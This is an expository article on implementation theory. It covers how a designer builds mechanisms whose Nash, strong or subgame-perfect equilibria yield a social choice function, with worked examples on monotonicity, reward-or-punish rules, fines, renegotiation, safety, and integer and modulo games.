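# Implementing social choice functions when agents can deviate alone or together

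## What the designer must achieve and which deviations count

Implementation theory is a branch of game theory that studies how a designer can bring about good collective decisions, such as a committee's choice among several candidates or a community's division of a stock of goods. The best decision depends on the members' preferences, which the members know but the designer does not. The designer therefore writes rules that fix which messages each member may send and which decision follows from each combination of messages. The members then play the resulting game in their own interest. According to *The Paradox of Strategic Altruism* (2026), Leonid Hurwicz formalized the problem in 1972, when he asked whether a planner can design a game whose equilibrium outcomes coincide with those that a given social choice rule recommends. Eric Maskin gave the foundational general answer in a paper that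 circulated from 1977 and was published in 1999.

Whether such a game exists depends on what the players can do together. A game may withstand any one player who tries to manipulate the result alone, yet fail if two players coordinate their messages beforehand. Game theorists capture this difference in how they define equilibrium. The more kinds of deviation an equilibrium has to survive, the fewer equilibria a game has.

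### The designer's problem

*Implementation Theory* (Maskin and Sjostrom, 2002) presents the standard model, which has a finite set of agents, numbered 1 to n, a set of outcomes, and a set of possible states. A state, written θ, fully describes all agents' preferences. Agent i's payoff from outcome a in state θ is uᵢ(a, θ). The designer knows only which states are possible, but the agents know which state holds, and each knows that the others know it. This assumption of complete information fits a few partners who have worked together for years better than it fits a national electorate.

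A social choice rule (SCR) assigns one or more acceptable outcomes to each state. For example, an SCR might accept every weakly Pareto optimal outcome, meaning every outcome to which no alternative is strictly preferred by all agents. A social choice function (SCF) assigns exactly one outcome to each state. Majority voting between two candidates is an SCF if the number of voters is odd and nobody is indifferent. The rule describes what the designer thinks should happen, but it does not guarantee that the agents will cooperate.

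A mechanism, or game form, consists of a set of messages for each agent and an outcome function h, which assigns an outcome to every message profile (one message from each agent). All agents send their messages at the same time. A ballot paper is a simple message, but the theory allows far richer ones, in which an agent announces every agent's preferences and adds a number. Such mechanisms are used to find out which rules can be implemented at all, so the designer may use any messages that help. Maskin and Sjostrom do not intend them to be realistic.

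The mechanism fully implements a rule F if, in every state θ, the set of equilibrium outcomes equals F(θ). Each outcome that the rule prescribes must therefore arise in some equilibrium, and no equilibrium may produce any other outcome. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (Novikov, 2026) distinguishes full implementation from two weaker goals. Weak implementation requires that an equilibrium exist and that every equilibrium outcome be acceptable, though some acceptable outcomes may never occur. Partial implementation requires only that at least one equilibrium have an acceptable outcome. For an SCF, full and weak implementation are equivalent, since the only non-empty subset of a one-member set is the set itself. Full implementation is still more demanding than partial implementation, and most of the difficulty comes from this difference. Auction design belongs to the partial tradition,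 as Xiong notes in *Nash implementation by stochastic mechanisms* (2022).

### Why a truthful equilibrium is not enough

Ideally, a mechanism would give each agent a dominant strategy, a message that is best whatever the others send, so that agents need not guess at one another's behavior. But Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite showed in the 1970s that this requirement is very restrictive. If agents may hold any strict ranking of a finite set of outcomes, and a voting rule can select at least three of them, then honest reporting is a dominant strategy for everyone only if the rule always follows the wishes of one fixed agent, a dictator.

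Nash equilibrium is a weaker requirement, because each agent's message only has to be best against the messages that the others actually send. With complete information and at least three agents, the designer can then use a simple scheme that Maskin and Sjostrom describe. She asks every agent to report the whole state, ignores a single dissenting report, and carries out what the SCF prescribes for the state on which the others agree. If everyone reports the true state, no agent can change the outcome by changing only his own report, so truth-telling is a Nash equilibrium in every state.

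The same reasoning applies if the true state is θ and all agents report some other state θ′. No single agent can change the outcome, so f(θ′) is an equilibrium outcome in state θ. Every unanimous report is therefore an equilibrium in every state. The scheme partially implements any SCF, but the designer can predict almost nothing about which outcome will occur.

If people tend to tell the truth when lying brings them no benefit, there is some reason to expect the truthful equilibrium when the agents disagree about which lie they would like. There is much less reason to expect it when all of them prefer f(θ′) to f(θ) in state θ, because the unanimous lie is then an equilibrium that makes every agent better off than honesty would. Requiring full implementation removes the need to predict which equilibrium the agents will settle on, but the designer must then find and eliminate every bad equilibrium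 while preserving the good one.

### Three answers to the question of who may deviate

Let m be a message profile. It is a Nash equilibrium in state θ if no agent can gain by changing his own message while the others keep theirs:

uᵢ(h(m), θ) ≥ uᵢ(h(m′), θ) for every agent i and every profile m′ that differs from m only in i's message.

Maskin and Sjostrom put the same condition in terms of sets. Agent i's attainable set at m contains the outcomes he can bring about by changing only his own message. His lower contour set at an outcome contains everything he finds no better than that outcome in the given state. The profile m is a Nash equilibrium exactly when each agent's attainable set at m lies inside his lower contour set at h(m). This version is useful to a designer because it separates the attainable sets, which her mechanism fixes, from the lower contour sets, which depend on the state.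 Maskin monotonicity, the main condition for Nash implementation, comes directly from comparing the two.

Robert Aumann introduced strong equilibrium in 1959 to cover groups as well as individuals. A coalition is any non-empty set of agents, including a single agent and the whole group. In the form that Maskin (1978) uses in *Implementation and Strong Nash Equilibrium*, a profile m is a strong equilibrium in state θ if every joint change of messages leaves at least one participant no better off:

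for every coalition C and every profile m′ that differs from m only in the messages of members of C, some agent i in C has uᵢ(h(m), θ) ≥ uᵢ(h(m′), θ).

The agents outside coalition C keep their messages fixed, as the other agents do in the definition of Nash equilibrium. Since a single agent counts as a coalition, every strong equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium. Strong equilibrium requires checking every coalition rather than only each individual, which means seven coalitions for three agents and 1,023 for ten.

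A deviation upsets a strong equilibrium only if every member of the coalition strictly gains. The definition assumes that an agent who would be exactly as well off as before does not join. A stricter variant also rules out joint moves that harm no member and help at least one. Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2026), in *Computing Equilibrium beyond Unilateral Deviation*, call this variant "strictly strong". *Strong Nash equilibria and mixed strategies* (2015) calls it "super strong" and points to classes of games that have a strong equilibrium but no super strong one. The distinction matters only where agents can be indifferent. If all rankings of outcomes are strict and the agents do not randomize, a joint move that changes the outcome makes each member better or worse off, so a move that harms no member must benefit them all.

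A strong equilibrium must withstand every joint deviation that benefits all its participants, including plans that the participants would immediately break. The Prisoners' Dilemma shows why this requirement may be too strict. In the version in *Coalition-Proof Equilibrium* (Moreno and Wooders, 1996), two players receive 1 each if both cooperate and 0 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector receives 2 and the other player loses 1. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, and it is not strong, because both players gain by jointly switching to cooperation. The game therefore has no strong equilibrium. But an agreement to cooperate would not last, since each player does better by defecting if the other cooperates. Moreno and Wooders conclude that such a plan should not rule out mutual defection.

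Bernheim, Peleg and Whinston (1987) developed this idea in *Coalition-Proof Nash Equilibria I* for players who can talk freely before the game but cannot make binding commitments. A coalition-proof equilibrium is a message profile that withstands every coalitional deviation that is itself safe from further deviations by part of the coalition. The exact definition is recursive, starting from single agents. Mutual defection in the Prisoners' Dilemma is coalition-proof. Every strong equilibrium is coalition-proof, and every coalition-proof equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium.

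The appropriate equilibrium concept depends on the agents' circumstances. Bidders who have never met may be unable to coordinate, and Nash equilibrium then seems sufficient. Colleagues who can talk in private but cannot sign contracts fit the assumptions of Bernheim and colleagues. If group members can sign binding contracts or punish a defector later, the larger set of deviations considered under strong equilibrium becomes credible. *Strong Nash equilibria and mixed strategies* reports the usual complaint that strong equilibrium is too demanding, as it allows unlimited private communication, and in many games no strong equilibrium exists. Existence matters to a designer because a rule prescribes an outcome in every state, so a mechanism without an equilibrium in some state does not implement the rule.

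### Two meanings of "multilateral deviation"

The literature applies the term "multilateral deviation" to two different things, and the confusion can make a mechanism look safer than it is.

Maskin proved his main theorem with the canonical mechanism, and most later papers rely on it. Xiong describes it as sorting message profiles into three cases: consensus, unilateral deviation and multilateral deviation. The last case covers every profile in which more than one agent departs from any common report. "Multilateral disagreement" is a better name, because the case describes only a pattern of messages, and the agents need not have coordinated or started from a consensus.

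Liu and colleagues, by contrast, use "deviation" to mean a coalitional deviation, in which a group of agents starts from a given profile and changes its messages together while everyone else's messages stay fixed. The criterion is whether the group's members gain. Such a deviation need not end in disagreement. If all the agents in the reporting scheme described above switch together from the true state to the same false one, the whole group has deviated, but all the agents send the same report both before and after.

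A designer who cares only about Nash equilibrium still needs a rule for multilateral disagreement, because the outcome function must assign an outcome to every profile. More importantly, a profile with such disagreement might itself be a bad equilibrium. Suppose there are at least four agents and the designer assigns the same outcome d to every case of multilateral disagreement. If all the agents send different reports, a single agent who changes his report can match at most one of the others. The profile is still one of multilateral disagreement and the outcome is still d, so nobody can gain by deviating alone. Therefore d is a Nash equilibrium outcome in every state, including states where the social choice function does not select it.

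Maskin's remedy makes these profiles unstable by adding a contest over who picks the outcome. An agent who is not getting his favorite outcome can then obtain it by changing the number in his message. This works against bad Nash equilibria but offers no protection against coalitions, because the test for Nash equilibrium compares a consensus only with profiles that differ from it in one message. Two agents may be able to use the same contest to leave the good equilibrium together, by creating a disagreement on purpose, arranging their numbers so that one of them wins, and choosing an outcome that both prefer.

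### How a stricter equilibrium helps and hurts

Implementation in strong equilibrium is not always harder than implementation in Nash equilibrium. A message profile that resists deviations by coalitions also resists deviations by individuals, so every strong equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium. But full implementation also requires that the mechanism have no unwanted equilibria, and the stricter concept may eliminate some of these.

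Maskin gives a very small example, with two agents and two outcomes. Agent 1 chooses a row and agent 2 a column:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | a | a |
| **Bottom** | a | b |

The rule to implement selects b if both agents prefer b, and a otherwise. When both prefer b, Bottom and Right form a Nash equilibrium with the correct outcome, b. Top and Left also form a Nash equilibrium, but its outcome is a. Neither agent can reach b alone, because agent 1 would have to move to Bottom and agent 2 to Right at the same time. The mechanism therefore does not implement the rule in Nash equilibrium. If coalitions can also deviate, Top and Left no longer form an equilibrium, because both agents gain by making that joint move, and b is the only equilibrium outcome left.

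In the other three states, at least one agent prefers a. That agent can enforce a alone by choosing Top or Left, so b is never an equilibrium outcome. Top and Left form a strong equilibrium in each of these states, because both agents would have to deviate to change the outcome and at least one of them prefers a. The mechanism therefore implements the rule in strong equilibrium but not in Nash equilibrium.

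Top and Left can also be read as "I prefer a", and Bottom and Right as "I prefer b". Under this reading, the mechanism asks both agents for their preferences and applies the rule to their answers, and honesty is a Nash equilibrium in every state. *Reasoning about Social Choice Functions* (2011) contains an example with the same structure, in which two agents who both prefer b both claim to prefer a, and neither can get b by deviating alone.

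No two-agent mechanism can implement this rule in Nash equilibrium. Suppose one did. When agent 1 prefers a and agent 2 prefers b, the rule selects a, so some equilibrium must produce a. In that equilibrium, agent 2 has no reply that yields b, or he would use it, so agent 1's message guarantees a. By the same argument for the opposite state, agent 2 also has a message that guarantees a. If both agents send these messages, the outcome is a and neither can change it alone. The profile is therefore a Nash equilibrium in every state, even when both agents want b and the rule selects b, which is a contradiction. This is a special case of a theorem by Hurwicz and David Schmeidler, which *The Paradox of Strategic Altruism* also recounts: with two agents and all strict rankings possible, any weakly Pareto optimal rule that is Nash-implementable must be dictatorial.

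The Prisoners' Dilemma shows how a stricter equilibrium concept can make a mechanism fail. Viewed as a mechanism, the game has four outcomes, one for each combination of actions. Suppose the designer's rule prescribes the outcome of mutual defection, much as a regulator might want two firms to compete rather than fix prices. The mechanism implements this rule in Nash equilibrium, because mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium. But it has no strong equilibrium, because both players would gain by switching to cooperation together.

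Maskin and Sjostrom observe that refinements of Nash equilibrium seem to help designers more often than they hurt, though they cite a rule that is implementable in Nash equilibrium but not in one of its refinements. They mean refinements that exclude careless or implausible behavior by individuals. Resistance to coalitions is different in practice. Maskin's results for Nash equilibrium were largely positive, but he described his later results for strong equilibrium as negative on the whole. The two-by-two example is an exception to that pattern.

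The designer cannot choose an equilibrium concept just because it suits her rule, since whether the agents can coordinate depends on them and their surroundings. A mechanism that relies on a coalition to break a bad equilibrium will fail if the agents cannot talk. A designer who does not know whether they can coordinate may look for double implementation, in which one mechanism yields exactly the prescribed outcomes under each of two equilibrium concepts.

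### An example with three agents

The following SCF has three agents, four outcomes (a, b, c and d) and two possible states, S and T. Each ranking runs from best to worst.

| | State S | State T |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | b, a, c, d | b, c, a, d |
| Agent 2 | d, b, a, c | b, d, a, c |
| Agent 3 | c, b, a, d | c, b, a, d |
| Outcome that f prescribes | **a** | **b** |

The designer and the agents know the whole table, but only the agents know which column is true. The designer must find a mechanism whose every equilibrium leads to a in state S and to b in state T. All the rankings are strict, so the two versions of strong equilibrium coincide here as long as the mechanism uses no lotteries and the agents do not randomize.

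## Dealing with one dissenter: monotonicity and reward-or-punish rules

In this example too, every unanimous lie would be an equilibrium if the designer ignored a single dissenter, so she has to give a dissenter some influence over the outcome. If she gives him too much, he will also object to truthful reports in the hope of getting something better. The right amount depends on how the agents' rankings differ between the states, and for some social choice functions no amount prevents both problems.

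### The monotonicity condition

A rule satisfies Maskin monotonicity if an outcome that it selects in one state, and that falls in nobody's ranking when the state changes, is still selected. Let Lᵢ(a, θ) be agent i's lower contour set at a in state θ. The rule F is monotonic if the following holds for every outcome a and all states θ and θ′:

if a ∈ F(θ) and Lᵢ(a, θ) ⊆ Lᵢ(a, θ′) for every agent i, then a ∈ F(θ′).

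Maskin proved that every rule that a mechanism can fully implement in Nash equilibrium has this property. Maskin and Sjostrom give a short proof. Suppose a mechanism implements F, and F selects a in state θ. Then some message profile m is a Nash equilibrium in θ with outcome a, so every outcome that agent i can obtain by changing only his own message lies in Lᵢ(a, θ). If Lᵢ(a, θ) ⊆ Lᵢ(a, θ′) for every agent i, nobody can gain by deviating from m in state θ′ either. So m is also an equilibrium in θ′, and because the mechanism implements F, a must belong to F(θ′).

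The proof holds for any messages and any outcome function, so no mechanism can get around the condition. The function in the three-agent example satisfies monotonicity. It selects a in S but not in T, which monotonicity allows because c overtakes a in agent 1's ranking from S to T. It selects b in T but not in S, which is also allowed because d overtakes b in agent 2's ranking from T to S.

Many familiar voting rules are not monotonic. One is the plurality rule, which selects the candidate with the most first places. Suppose that of seven voters, three rank a first, two rank b first, and two have the ranking c, b, a. Candidate a wins. If the last two voters change their ranking to b, c, a, then b wins with four first places, even though a has not fallen in anyone's ranking. Maskin and Sjostrom note that Borda's rule, which awards points for each position in a ranking, is not monotonic either.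 With three or more candidates, no mechanism can implement plurality or Borda in Nash equilibrium, even in the weak sense.

Moore and Repullo (1988), in *Subgame Perfect Implementation*, show that monotonicity also restricts how a community can share costs. Suppose every household values a bridge at 1, and the bridge costs less than the number of households. The community builds it and divides the cost in some way. In another state, one household values the bridge at 100 and the rest still value it at 1. The bridge with the old division of costs has not fallen in anyone's ranking, so a monotonic function must keep that division and cannot charge the one household more for valuing the bridge more.

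Social choice functions are harder to implement when the set of possible preferences is large. If all strict rankings are possible and an SCF can select at least three outcomes, monotonicity makes reporting one's own ranking honestly a dominant strategy. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a Nash-implementable SCF must then be dictatorial, so the designer can implement no more SCFs in Nash equilibrium than in dominant strategies. It helps if she can rule out some preferences, as in the example with two states, or if she accepts several outcomes in a state. For example, the rule that accepts every weakly Pareto optimal outcome is monotonic whatever the possible preferences.

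### Consensus and the lone dissenter

Maskin's canonical mechanism turns the condition into the rules of a game. Every agent announces a state, an outcome and a number. For an SCF f, two of the rules work as follows.

- Consensus rule: if all agents announce the same state θ together with the outcome f(θ), the designer carries out f(θ).
- Reward-or-punish rule: if all agents except j announce θ and f(θ), and j announces something else, the designer grants the outcome that j names if it lies in Lⱼ(f(θ), θ). Otherwise she carries out f(θ).

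The designer thus judges the dissenter's request by the preferences the others attribute to him. If their report is true, she grants him only outcomes he finds no better than f(θ), so objecting cannot benefit him. If their report is false, she may grant him an outcome he actually prefers to f(θ).

A dissenter can reach exactly the lower contour set Lⱼ(f(θ), θ). The designer grants any request inside this set, and any other request leaves him with f(θ), which also belongs to it. In the three-agent example, a single agent can therefore obtain the following outcomes by departing from a consensus:

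| Unanimous report | Outcome | Agent 1 can obtain | Agent 2 can obtain | Agent 3 can obtain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | a | a, c, d | a, c | a, d |
| T | b | a, b, c, d | a, b, c, d | a, b, d |

Suppose the true state is T and all three agents report S. Agent 1 then asks for c. According to the others' report, he prefers a to c, so the request appears not to benefit him and the designer grants it. But in state T agent 1 prefers c to a, so he gains, and the false consensus is not an equilibrium. Neither of the other agents would object to the false consensus, because in T agent 2 still prefers a to c and agent 3 still prefers a to d.

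Now suppose the true state is S and all three agents report T. Agent 2 asks for d. The designer grants the request because agent 2 would rank b first in state T, but in S he ranks d above b. This case is more surprising because in S all three agents prefer b, which the lie would give them, to a, which the truth would. Agent 2 still deviates from the lie because he prefers d to b.

Agent 1 cannot overturn a truthful report of S. In that state he would like to replace a with b, but the designer refuses because b lies outside his lower contour set at a. If she granted b whenever he objected to a report of S, he would object in both states, and she would learn nothing about which one is true.

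The same reasoning covers any monotonic SCF. A truthful consensus is always an equilibrium, since each agent's attainable set equals his true lower contour set. If the agents agree on θ when the state is θ′, and f(θ) = f(θ′), the outcome is still correct. If the two outcomes differ, monotonicity implies that some agent j strictly prefers an outcome x in Lⱼ(f(θ), θ) to f(θ) in state θ′. Agent j can then blow the whistle by asking for x. The designer need not know in advance who j is, because the rule offers every agent the same opportunity.

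The whistle-blower's reward usually differs from the outcome the designer wants. In state T she wants b, but agent 1's objection leads to c. She relies on the prospect of the objection to keep the agents from settling on the lie.

The canonical mechanism handles multilateral disagreement, which these two rules do not cover, through a contest over who picks the outcome. Maskin and Sjostrom show that, with at least three agents, the complete mechanism implements every monotonic social choice rule that also satisfies no veto power, which requires the rule to select any outcome that all agents, or all but one, rank first.

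### Why two agents are harder

The reward-or-punish rule works only if the designer can tell who is dissenting. When two agents send the same report and a third does not, she treats the third as the dissenter. If there are only two agents and they disagree, she cannot tell which one departed from the truth.

A designer wants to give an item to whichever of two agents needs it more, but each says that his own need is greater. If she gives the item to either agent, she rewards him for lying in the state where the other needs it more. She needs an outcome that deters both agents from lying, such as withholding the item.

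Maskin and Sjostrom state the general requirement. Suppose agent 1 sends his equilibrium message for state θ and agent 2 sends his for state θ′. The result must be some outcome x such that

x ∈ L₁(f(θ′), θ′) and x ∈ L₂(f(θ), θ).

The first part ensures that agent 1 does not gain by acting as if the state were θ when it is θ′. The second ensures that agent 2 does not gain by acting as if the state were θ′ when it is θ. Such a common punishment must exist for every ordered pair of states, but its existence is not sufficient. In the item example, withholding the item would meet this requirement, but both people want it in both states. Because their rankings never change, the social choice function would still violate monotonicity.

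Economic settings usually have a common punishment. For example, in an economy where two people exchange goods, the designer can leave both with nothing. Maskin and Sjostrom describe a mechanism that uses this punishment to implement any monotonic rule that always gives each person something.

The obstacle is much greater when agents may hold any strict ranking. By Hurwicz and Schmeidler's theorem, every implementable rule that is weakly Pareto optimal is then dictatorial. The proof is based on which outcomes an agent can force.

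For any outcome a, one of the two agents must be able to obtain a whatever message the other sends. If neither could, each agent would have a message that prevents the other from obtaining a. Suppose they send these messages and the outcome is x. In the state where both rank a first and x second, neither can improve on x alone, so x is an equilibrium outcome even though both prefer a. This contradicts weak Pareto optimality.

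The same agent must always be able to obtain any outcome, which makes him a dictator. Otherwise agent 1 could always obtain some outcome a, and agent 2 could always obtain another outcome b. In the state where agent 1 ranks a first and agent 2 ranks b first, each would deviate from any profile that did not give him his favorite, so the mechanism would have no equilibrium.

### Fines and a bonus in two stages

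Moore and Repullo avoided both the monotonicity requirement and the two-agent problem by having the agents move in stages. They assume that agents play a subgame-perfect equilibrium, a Nash equilibrium in which each agent's plan is optimal even at points of the game that play does not reach. This rules out threats that an agent would not want to carry out when the time came.

Maskin and Sjostrom present a two-stage mechanism in this style for two agents who can pay money. Suppose a machine is worth either 100 or 40 to a buyer and nothing to its seller. Both know the value, but a court does not. They want to trade at half the value, either 50 or 20. This SCF is not monotonic. When the value rises from 40 to 100, buying at 20 becomes more attractive to the buyer and no less attractive to the seller, so a monotonic function would have to keep the price at 20.

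In stage 1, the buyer and seller announce the machine's value at the same time. If they agree, they trade at half the announced value. If they disagree, the buyer pays a fine of 150 and the game moves to stage 2, where he chooses whether to pay the designer a further 70 for the machine. A buyer who values the machine at 100 takes it, and one who values it at 40 leaves it. He owes the fine either way, so it does not influence his choice. The seller receives a bonus of 100 if the buyer's choice confirms the seller's announcement, and pays a fine of 150 if it contradicts it.

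The table gives the payoffs, with the buyer's first, when the buyer chooses in his own interest in stage 2.

| True value | Buyer announces | Seller announces 100 | Seller announces 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 50, 50 | −120, −150 |
| 100 | 40 | −120, 100 | 80, 20 |
| 40 | 100 | −10, 50 | −150, 100 |
| 40 | 40 | −150, −150 | 20, 20 |

The seller does best by telling the truth whatever the buyer announces. If the buyer is truthful, the seller avoids the fine by agreeing, and if the buyer lies, the seller earns the bonus by contradicting him. The bonus has to exceed 50, the most the seller can earn by agreeing to a lie. The buyer always does better by matching the seller's announcement than by paying the fine, so he tells the truth too. In equilibrium nobody pays a fine. The designer never has to add money, because the buyer's fine covers the bonus.

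The order of moves matters. Suppose the machine is worth 100, both announce 40, and the buyer plans to refuse the machine if the seller contradicts him. The seller would then pay 150 for telling the truth, so he goes along with the lie. This is a Nash equilibrium, but it depends on an empty threat. Once the seller has contradicted him, the buyer would give up a gain of 30 by refusing a machine worth 100 at a price of 70, so under subgame perfection he buys it.

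In Moore and Repullo's own version, one agent announces his preferences and another may challenge the announcement. The first then chooses between two options designed to show whether his announcement was true. The two agents then swap roles. With more than two agents, a third can receive the fines, so no money leaves the group. For each agent, only one other agent needs to know his preferences. Moore and Repullo conclude that in settings with a divisible private good, such as money, designers can implement almost any rule in at most three stages. With two agents, designers also need an outcome bad enough to punish both.

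### What happened in the laboratory

The mechanism depends on the buyer treating the next choice as an ordinary purchase, even though he has just paid a heavy fine. In the numerical example, if he refuses to buy, he gives up 30 but the seller loses 250, because a bonus of 100 becomes a fine of 150. If sellers expect this, they will not challenge lies.

Fehr, Powell and Wilkening (2021), in *Behavioral Constraints on the Design of Subgame-Perfect Implementation Mechanisms*, tested this type of mechanism with buyers and sellers. Their *Online Appendix* (2021) describes the game. After the seller chooses how much effort to make, both players know what the good is worth to the buyer. The buyer announces a value, and the seller either accepts the corresponding price or challenges the announcement. A challenged buyer pays a fine and receives a counter-offer. If he buys, the seller receives the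 counter-offer price and the buyer's fine. If he refuses, there is no trade and the seller pays a fine.

In such a game, the counter-offer price must lie above the announced value and below the next higher possible value, so that a self-interested buyer accepts only if he has understated. For the machine, an announcement of 40 could lead to a counter-offer at 70. The seller must also earn more by challenging a lie than by accepting it, and a buyer who is challenged must end up worse off than if he had told the truth. Under these conditions, standard theory predicts that the buyer will announce the true value and the seller will not challenge it.

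The players did not behave this way. Fehr and colleagues found that the large fines provoked some players to retaliate against legitimate challenges, carrying out a threat that was supposed to be empty. The researchers regard the sellers' reluctance to challenge lies as the mechanism's main weakness.

To explain the pattern, they add a taste for retaliation to the players' preferences. A player feels aggrieved if he expects less than the agreed pricing rule would have given him, and he will then pay to reduce the other's earnings. A buyer who has lied and been challenged compares what refusal costs him with what it costs the seller:

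(value − counter-offer price) / (counter-offer price + buyer's fine + seller's fine).

The buyer refuses if he would give up more than this amount to take one unit of money from the seller. Raising the fines lowers this amount, so harsher punishments meant to deter lying also make retaliation cheaper. Fehr and colleagues prove that, unless the price is the same for all values, any mechanism of this form will fail for some distribution of retaliatory tastes, even if buyers and sellers are equally vengeful on average.

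Aghion, Fehr and colleagues (2014), in *Subgame Perfect Implementation under Perfect and Almost Perfect Information*, also observed many failures of truth-telling when both players knew the good's value exactly. They attributed these failures to players' beliefs that their trading partners might be irrational. The explanations overlap, because a seller who expects the buyer to refuse the counter-offer, whether from confusion or spite, has reason not to make an accurate challenge. But they suggest different remedies, since better instructions might remove confusion, while a buyer who understands the game may still want revenge.

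Fehr and colleagues then redesigned the mechanism so that sellers would feel aggrieved exactly when they should challenge. Rates of truth-telling and efficiency were high under the new version, which supports the explanation based on retaliation. The designer therefore has to know something about what makes her agents feel aggrieved, as well as their preferences over outcomes.

Another response is to do without fines. Echenique and Núñez (2026), in *Compromise by "Multimatum"*, propose a staged mechanism for two agents who choose from a continuous range of policies. Agent 1 offers a set of policies. Agent 2 either picks one of them or makes a counter-offer, a set at least as large, from which agent 1 must pick. Suppose policies run from 0 to 1, agent 1 wants the lowest possible number and agent 2 the highest. If agent 1 offers all policies from 0 to 0.3, agent 2 can counter with those from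 0.7 to 1, and the best agent 1 can then pick is 0.7. Agent 1 does best by offering all policies from 0 to 0.5. Agent 2 then picks 0.5, since no counter-offer would get him more. Echenique and Núñez prove that the equilibrium outcomes are exactly the compromises that maximize the smaller of the two agents' shares, where an agent's share is the proportion of policies that the agent finds no better than the chosen one. The mechanism can avoid fines because it implements only this rule, whereas Moore and Repullo's construction covers almost any rule.

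### Punishments that nobody would carry out

Every mechanism so far depends on outcomes that should never occur. Such an outcome will not deter an agent who expects someone to replace it with a better one.

Maskin and Sjostrom point out that an objection reveals information, after which the designer herself may no longer want to follow her own rules. In the three-agent example, agent 1's request for c against a report of S suggests that the state is T, where the designer wants b. If she responded by carrying out b, agent 1 would ask for c in state S as well, because he ranks b first in both states, and the agents would no longer all truthfully report S. She therefore has to commit to granting c even though she would then prefer b.

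The agents may also change the outcome among themselves. Maskin and Moore (1999), in *Implementation and Renegotiation*, study agents who cannot promise to leave a bad outcome in place. In their example, agent 1 always has the ranking x, z, y. Agent 2 has the ranking z, x, y in state P and y, x, z in state Q. The rule prescribes x in P and y in Q. Without renegotiation, the designer can implement the rule by letting agent 2 choose between x and y. But if he chooses y in state P, both agents would rather have x or z. Replacing y with x would still give the prescribed outcome, but if they would replace it with z, agent 2 chooses y to get z, his favorite in that state. Maskin and Moore show that no mechanism can then implement the rule.

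Agents may renegotiate the outcome a mechanism selects. The theory still applies if they can predict the renegotiated outcome, and if that outcome leaves no further mutual gains and makes nobody worse off than the original. The designer then replaces each outcome of the mechanism with its renegotiated version, and uses a monotonicity condition adjusted for this change instead of Maskin's.

Renegotiation can weaken a mechanism by removing punishments, and it can also remove the differences in preference that reveal the state. In the machine example, suppose that after the buyer refuses the machine at 70, the two bargain again and split the gains equally. A buyer who values it at 100 would then get it for 50, so he refuses at 70, just as a buyer who values it at 40 does. A designer who foresees this can make their choices differ again by lowering the stage 2 price to 35. The high-value buyer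 then gains 65 by taking the machine and 50 by waiting, while the low-value buyer gains 5 by taking it and 20 by waiting.

Lost punishments are harder to replace, and Maskin and Moore consider them the more serious problem in typical contracts. If two parties always renegotiate until no mutual gains remain, the designer cannot lower one party's payoff without raising the other's. She may be able to punish both with a lottery between efficient outcomes, if both dislike risk enough to prefer a certain outcome to the lottery. A simpler solution is to include a third party who can receive fines. He need not know the state, but he may collude with one of the other two.

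### Punishments that the designer cannot accept

Even if nobody renegotiates, an agent may deviate by mistake. In the canonical mechanism, one wrong message in state S can produce d, which agents 1 and 3 both rank last. In *Safe Implementation*, Gavan and Penta therefore require acceptable outcomes after deviations as well as correct outcomes in equilibrium. For each state θ, the designer specifies a set A(θ) of acceptable outcomes, which includes those the rule prescribes. The mechanism is safe if the outcome stays in A(θ) whenever up to k agents deviate from an equilibrium in state θ.

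The designer does not know the state when she decides which punishments to allow, and she has to learn it from the same agents the punishments are meant to discipline. In one of Gavan and Penta's examples, a competition authority chooses among keeping three national monopolies, opening the markets, and letting one indebted firm go bankrupt. It wants to keep the monopolies when demand in that firm's market is low and to open the markets when demand is medium or high. Bankruptcy is acceptable only when demand is high. To stop the firms from claiming that demand is low when it is high, the authority has to use bankruptcy as a deterrent. But then a single deviation could also cause bankruptcy when demand is low. The authority can implement its rule in Nash equilibrium, but not safely.

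Gavan and Penta's main condition, comonotonicity, strengthens Maskin's in two ways. First, an outcome that an SCF chooses in one state must still be chosen in another if it has not fallen relative to the outcomes that were acceptable in the first state. Its position relative to unacceptable outcomes no longer matters, because the designer cannot offer those to a whistle-blower. Second, the acceptable sets must satisfy a form of monotonicity. Comonotonicity is necessary for safe implementation in Nash equilibrium, and it is sufficient when combined with an adapted version of no veto power.

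How restrictive safety is depends on the setting. Gavan and Penta find economic applications in which it adds little or no restriction. They also show that if the range of possible preferences is rich enough, seemingly plausible safety requirements cannot be met under any equilibrium concept.

In the three-agent example, implementation fails under even the modest safety requirement that no mistake by one agent leaves anybody with his worst outcome. In both states, c is the worst outcome for agent 2, and d is the worst for agents 1 and 3, so only a and b are acceptable. In state S, every agent prefers b to a, so an equilibrium with outcome a survives only if no agent can reach b alone. Any deviation by one agent must therefore still lead to a. The same messages then form an equilibrium in state T, where the designer wants b, because agent 1 can no longer be rewarded with c for exposing the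 lie.

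## Dealing with several dissenters: integer games and modulo games

The consensus rule and the reward-or-punish rule assign outcomes only when all agents, or all but one, send the same report. The outcomes assigned to multilateral disagreement matter even to a designer who cares only about Nash equilibrium, because she has to rule out bad equilibria that contain a lone dissenter. From such a profile, any of the other agents can create multilateral disagreement by changing his own message, although no single agent can do so from a consensus.

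In the three-agent example, suppose the true state is T, agents 2 and 3 report S, and agent 1 exposes the lie by asking for c. The designer grants c, although she wants b. Agent 1 cannot do better, because his only alternatives are a and d, and agent 3 already has his favorite outcome. Only agent 2, who ranks c last, has a reason to deviate. If he abandons the report he shares with agent 3, no two agents agree. If the designer still chooses c in that case, agent 2 cannot avoid it, and the profile is an equilibrium with the wrong outcome.

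Any other fixed outcome would fail too, because the agents can disagree so widely that no single agent can change the outcome. The fixed outcome is then an equilibrium outcome in both states, although f prescribes a in S and b in T.

### The third rule

Maskin's canonical mechanism has a third rule, which applies whenever the other two do not. It uses the numbers in the agents' messages to decide who may choose the outcome. In the integer game, the number may be any positive integer. The agent with the largest number gets the outcome he named, and ties go to the agent with the lowest index.

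The modulo game needs only the numbers from 1 to n, where n is the number of agents. The designer adds up the announced numbers and divides the sum by n. The remainder is the index of the winner, with zero standing for agent n. Suppose three agents announce 2, 3 and 1. The sum is 6, so agent 3 wins. Agent 1 could have won by announcing 3 instead of 2, which makes the sum 7, and agent 2 by announcing 2 instead of 3, which makes it 5.

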